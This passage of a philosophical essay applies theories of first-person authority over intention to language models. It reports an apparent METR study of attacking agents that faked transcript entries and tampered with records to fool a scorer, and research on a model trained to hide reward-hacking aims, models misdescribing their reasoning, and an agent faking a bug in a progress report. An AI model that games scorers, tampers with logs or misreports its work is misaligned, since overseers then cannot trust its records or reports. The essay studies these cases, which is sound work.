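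The agents also didn't all pursue the same goal. One important coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's systems might control the programs that the agents were supposed to attack in their tests. When others looked and found no connection, it "seemed to lose interest", in METR's words, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget. An online posting of the report, with readers' comments, quotes an agent that acted as an interpreter itself. This agent worked out what another was probably trying to do, judged it malicious and refused to take part.

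METR cautions that the transcripts had small gaps and that at least 96 contained entries faked by agents, although the fakes it found were small and obvious tests. Chalmers had warned that a sophisticated system might find ways to evade a thought log, and here at least a fifth of the agents showed interest in tampering with their records. In the cases METR saw, the agents wanted to deceive the scorer, not people, and didn't seem interested in disguising their reasoning. This makes the reasoning better evidence than it might have been, but what a model writes before acting can still misrepresent why it acts.

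The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the investigators left much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5 per cent of the attackers were running. METR found that these assistants often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying, and worried that the assistants had given an "overly charitable" picture of it. An interpreter following Davidson's principle of charity tries to find a subject's beliefs reasonable, which doesn't require making its conduct look innocent. The assistants seem to have confused the two. METR also couldn't rule out that the assistants had misled it on purpose, so their own intentions needed interpreting too.

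The obvious way to choose between the two main motives would be to run the agents again, giving some an answer key and others a description of the scorer. But about 95 per cent of the attackers came from an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident, so METR couldn't question it. On Dennett's view, what that model would have done in the experiment still bears on which interpretation of the agents' behaviour in July is correct, even though nobody can run the experiment for now.

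## Artificial systems seen from the first-person side

If OpenAI had kept the model behind most of the July attack running, METR could have asked it what it was trying to do. An interpreter would have treated the answer as one more piece of behaviour to explain. If a person gave such an answer about her present intentions, Wright would let it settle the matter by default. Applying his conditions to a language model is an extrapolation, and so is using the experiments described below to test his view.

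Suppose an agent has spent an hour trying to repair a program. The programmer asks whether it is going to carry on, and it replies, "I intend to finish the task." For this agent the provisional equation reads:

C-conditions hold → (the agent intends to finish the task ↔ the agent judges that it intends to finish the task)

If the agent doesn't meet the conditions, it may still intend to finish, as a dog may intend to get under a fence, but its saying so doesn't settle whether it does.

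### The concept of intention, and who "I" is

Current models use the word "intend" competently. They can explain that one may hope to win a lottery but can hardly intend to. An agent that says it intends to finish a task also tends to act accordingly, for example by running a failed test again. If having a concept means using it correctly in reasoning and action, the agent probably has the concept of intention. Davidson would also require the right kind of history, but Wright does not.

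The word "I" causes more trouble, because on Wright's account the one who judges must be the one whose intention it is. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, point out that any language model could be given the record of another's conversation and act as if it had been taking part all along. Suppose a new model takes over the agent's work in this way halfway through the repair. It reads "I intend to finish the task" in the record and continues. If intentions belonged to models, that sentence would now be about the previous model's intention. It seems better to count the agent as the subject and the record as part of the agent, because the record carries the plan from one step to the next. Comșa and Shanahan reduce the problem by considering only what a model reports within a single response, but most intentions have to last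 longer than that.

### Judging, or only producing the sentence

A parrot could learn to say "I intend to finish the task" without judging anything. Comșa and Shanahan describe a model that seems to have done something similar. They asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and an account of its creative process. It reported that it had brainstormed, pictured a family of elephants on the savanna and read the poem aloud several times. The model could not read anything aloud, and Comșa and Shanahan conclude that it was imitating the accounts human writers give of their work. The agent's reply to the programmer could be an imitation too, since "I intend to finish" is just what a conscientious assistant would say.

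When Ruth judges that she intends to resign, she can say so, but she can also reason from that judgement silently, which is part of what distinguishes it from a mere sentence. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for states in Anthropic's Claude models that can likewise be both put into words and used in reasoning. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they estimated which internal pattern makes the model more likely, on average over many texts, to say that word now or later. They call the space these patterns make up the J-space.

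Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The pattern for "soccer" was active before the model answered, and when they swapped it for the pattern for "rugby", the model answered "rugby". On average, the J-space held only 6 or 7 per cent of the variance in a concept's internal representation, but swapping this part brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when all the rest was swapped. The model also used these patterns in silent reasoning. When told to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, it copied the sentence correctly while the patterns for "nine" and then "seven" became active.

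These experiments also suggest what it could mean for a model to attend to a question. In one, the model read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When the researchers asked it to continue the passage, it supplied an adjective, but the word "adjective" was not active in the J-space. It became active when they asked which part of speech would come next. Similarly, an agent might work steadily on a task but represent its intention to finish only when the programmer asks.

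So models have states that are available for both speech and reasoning, which is much of what a judgement needs. But the method yields only a list of words. If "finish", "task" and "intend" were all active, the agent might be judging that it intends to finish the task or that the programmer intends it to finish. Chalmers's point about "Kill humans" and "Don't kill humans" also applies here. Nobody could yet tell from such a list that the agent has made the judgement in Wright's equation.

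### Asking a model about planted thoughts

A fluent report proves little, so researchers need to know independently what state the model was in. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first released by Anthropic in 2025), Lindsey planted the state himself. He recorded a Claude model's *activations*, the numbers it computes layer by layer as it processes text, while it read requests such as "Tell me about bread". He then subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a pattern that represented bread. He told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

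Lindsey used 50 words as the planted concepts. With the pattern at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. He counted a trial as a success only if the model reported a planted thought before it mentioned the word, because otherwise the model could have worked out the answer from its own output. In 100 trials with nothing planted, it never claimed to notice anything. Planting a concept didn't make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions. But when Lindsey didn't explain the set-up and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept.

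Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large models that anyone can download, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported a planted thought in 54 per cent of its usable answers and Llama in 32 per cent, again with no false alarms. But neither named the right concept more than 14 per cent of the time at any layer. Three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald infer that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. They think a model names the right concept, when it does, because the planted pattern pushes it towards talking about that concept.

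The answers to their control questions also give reason for caution. At one setting where Qwen detected planted thoughts well, it claimed 29 per cent of the time to feel as though it had hands. The wording of the question also affects the answers. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a model's probability of correctly answering yes rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent when the question explained how a model might have access to its earlier states, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

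If Lederman and Mahowald are right, this kind of introspection is a poor basis for the authority Wright describes, because his account is about content. Ruth has authority over whether she intends to resign or to complain, but a model that can tell only that something odd is going on has no comparable authority, even if it is never wrong about that.

Models are also unreliable about how they reach an answer. Lindsey notes that they can misdescribe the mechanisms they use for calculations. In a case Anthropic reported in 2025, a model described the method of addition taught in school, although it had computed the sum in another way. Like the shoppers' mistakes about why they chose their stockings, these are mistakes about causes, so they don't show that a model is wrong about what it intends. But they are a reason not to treat a model's explanation of its conduct as a record of what produced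 it.

### What should count as introspection

By Comșa and Shanahan's low standard, a model's report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. The poem fails this test, but they think another case passes. A model's *temperature* is a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. Gemini 1.0 Pro can't look up its temperature. When they asked it to write a sentence about elephants and then judge its temperature, it wrote a plain sentence at a low setting and answered "low". At a high setting, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high".

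In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object that this standard is too broad. If an experimenter takes your temperature while you sleep and shows you the thermometer when you wake, you can correctly say whether you have a fever, but you haven't found out by introspection. They propose that a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

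In tests, four models from OpenAI and Google nearly always reported a high temperature after a request for a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a request for a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. They were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's, and they did no better than chance at either task. If the temperature can be guessed from the text at all, any careful reader can guess it.

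A model that infers its temperature from a sentence it wrote is relying on evidence about itself, as Ruth does when she notices how relieved she is after a cancelled interview. Wright would agree that this isn't the kind of self-knowledge he wants to explain.

### What self-deception would be

Wright's broad notion of self-deception covers the effects of a drug as well as motivated mistakes. It is doubtful whether a language model has motives for deceiving itself, but training might have an effect similar to the drug's.

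We should first set lying aside. Wright's equation is about what a subject judges, so a lie is no exception to it. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this from users. The words "reward" and "bias" were active in its J-space as it began to answer, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?", but they were not active in a comparison model without the hidden aim. If the first model denied having such an aim, the denial might be insincere.

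Another of their experiments comes closer to self-deception. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. Where it had a clear preference, they began its answer with the opposite choice and let it continue. The word "BUT" immediately became active in the J-space. Yet the model argued for the option it had not preferred in 88 per cent of cases, and never for the one it preferred. When they began its answer with a factual error or an obviously wrong claim about someone else's preference instead, it argued for the error only 3 per cent of the time.

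Whether this is self-deception depends on what we count as the model's judgement. If its judgement is what it writes, it has misjudged its own preference and produced reasons to match. If its judgement is the unspoken objection, it knows its preference and has written something else. We could ask a person again later and watch what she does. But a model's later answers will depend on the text already in the record, including the words the researchers put there, so asking again may only bring back the same reasons. This case concerns a preference, but an agent could misreport its intentions in the same way, and reading its stated reasoning wouldn't show that it had.

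### Statements that training has shaped

Wright would presume that a person isn't deceiving themselves. Whether the programmer may presume the same of his agent depends on how training affected statements like "I intend to finish the task".

A model's self-reports are not suspect merely because training shaped them. Children also learn from others when to say "I'm going to", and adults correct them. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives evidence that accurate self-reports can come from training. Before the training that turned it into an assistant, Google's Gemma3-27B claimed to detect a planted thought in about 40 per cent of trials, whether or not there was one. Afterwards it raised no false alarms and detected some of the real cases. The researchers also tested another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, at each stage of its training. The improvement appeared when the developers trained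 it on pairs of better and worse answers, not when it had only imitated good ones. The pairs did not need to cover any particular subject.

However, the same paper gives a reason to distrust the model's reports. The researchers suspected that learning to refuse requests had also taught Gemma to deny having thoughts or inner states. When they removed the direction in its activations associated with refusing, its detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. So when the unmodified model reports noticing nothing, training may have produced that answer even though its activations contain a sign of the planted thought. Such an effect of training resembles the drug in Wright's list more than a motive.

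A defender of the presumption can reply that this evidence concerns a class of statements, and that Wright requires definite evidence about the one in question. But a court that learns that a lawyer rehearsed a witness's answers doesn't have to prove any of them false before it looks for other support. How much support it needs depends on what the lawyer rehearsed. Developers train agents to complete tasks, and an agent that announced one step and then took another would often fail, so a trained agent's statements about what it will do next have had to fit its conduct to some extent. Developers can also train a model to say that it has no intentions, or that it only ever intends to help, without its conduct having to match. The programmer therefore has a reason to believe "I intend to finish the task" that he doesn't have for these more general claims.

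That policy is sensible, but it depends on what the programmer knows about the agent's training and record, whereas Wright's presumption has to come from the concept of intention itself.

Wright could reply that the concept of intention is the same whoever we apply it to, so the presumption must cover any rational subject that has the concept. His best reason for treating the presumption as part of the concept was that we can hardly imagine people who are wrong about nearly all their intentions, but we can easily imagine artificial agents like this. Engineers could train an agent to answer "I intend to stop" whenever asked, while it carried on repairing programs as well as before. Most people would say that it intended to finish and that its answers were false. Wright could deny that the agent was making judgements, but then we would have to check whether an agent's statements fit its conduct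 before treating them as judgements, and we would no longer be trusting them in advance.

### Tracking an intention and making it so

The experiments with planted thoughts test whether a model's reports track its inner states. Wright makes a different claim, that a subject's judgements help to determine her intentions. A model could pass every test of introspection even if its judgements did not help to determine its intentions, and its failing them all would not refute Wright. Song and colleagues ask whether a model can detect its own states better than an outsider can, but Wright never based a person's authority on detection.

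Experiments can't establish his equation either, since he holds that we know it by reflection. But they can bear on the extremal condition by supplying a better explanation. If researchers found a state that both guided a model's conduct and caused its reports about what it intended, they would have reason to prefer Holton's explanation for that model.

One of Lindsey's experiments points in that direction. He gave a model a sentence, asked for the word that came to mind, and forced the answer to be an unrelated word such as "bread". Then he asked whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey planted the pattern for "bread" in the activations before the forced answer, the model accepted the word as intended more often and invented a reason for thinking of it, much as people defended a photograph they hadn't chosen. Planting the pattern after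 the forced answer did not have this effect. The model therefore seems to check its answer against a trace of what it was about to say.

A defender of Wright could reply that the planted pattern may be only a tendency to produce a word, which is much less than an intention. They could add that the model was reporting on a past intention, while Wright's equation covers present ones, and that knowing Lindsey interfered is the kind of evidence that defeats the presumption. Still, if the model uses the same check when nobody has interfered, its answer depends on a fact that already exists about what it was going to say, which looks like tracking.

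Gurnee and colleagues tested the opposite direction, from what a model would say about itself to what it does. They took partial records of tasks and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" They then trained Claude Haiku 4.5 only on answers to these questions, which were short reflections based on Anthropic's written principles. The later tests did not ask the model to reflect. One test put it in the position of an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had faked one, and asked for a progress report. On a scale from 0 (full admission) to 1 (presenting the fake as real), the model's average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after training. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for 176 words related to ethics and reflection, the score rose back to 0.22.

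Changing what the model was disposed to say had therefore changed what it did. This gives some reason to rely on such statements, because it suggests that words and conduct can draw on the same internal patterns. It supports Wright less strongly, because the effect is causal, like the effect a person's belief that she has formed an intention may have on her. The model also never made the judgement it had learned to make, and for Wright a disposition to judge isn't enough.

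The training question was also about what to do, rather than what the model intended. The experiment therefore fits Moran's view, that people normally answer questions about what they intend by making up their minds about what to do, better than it fits Wright's.
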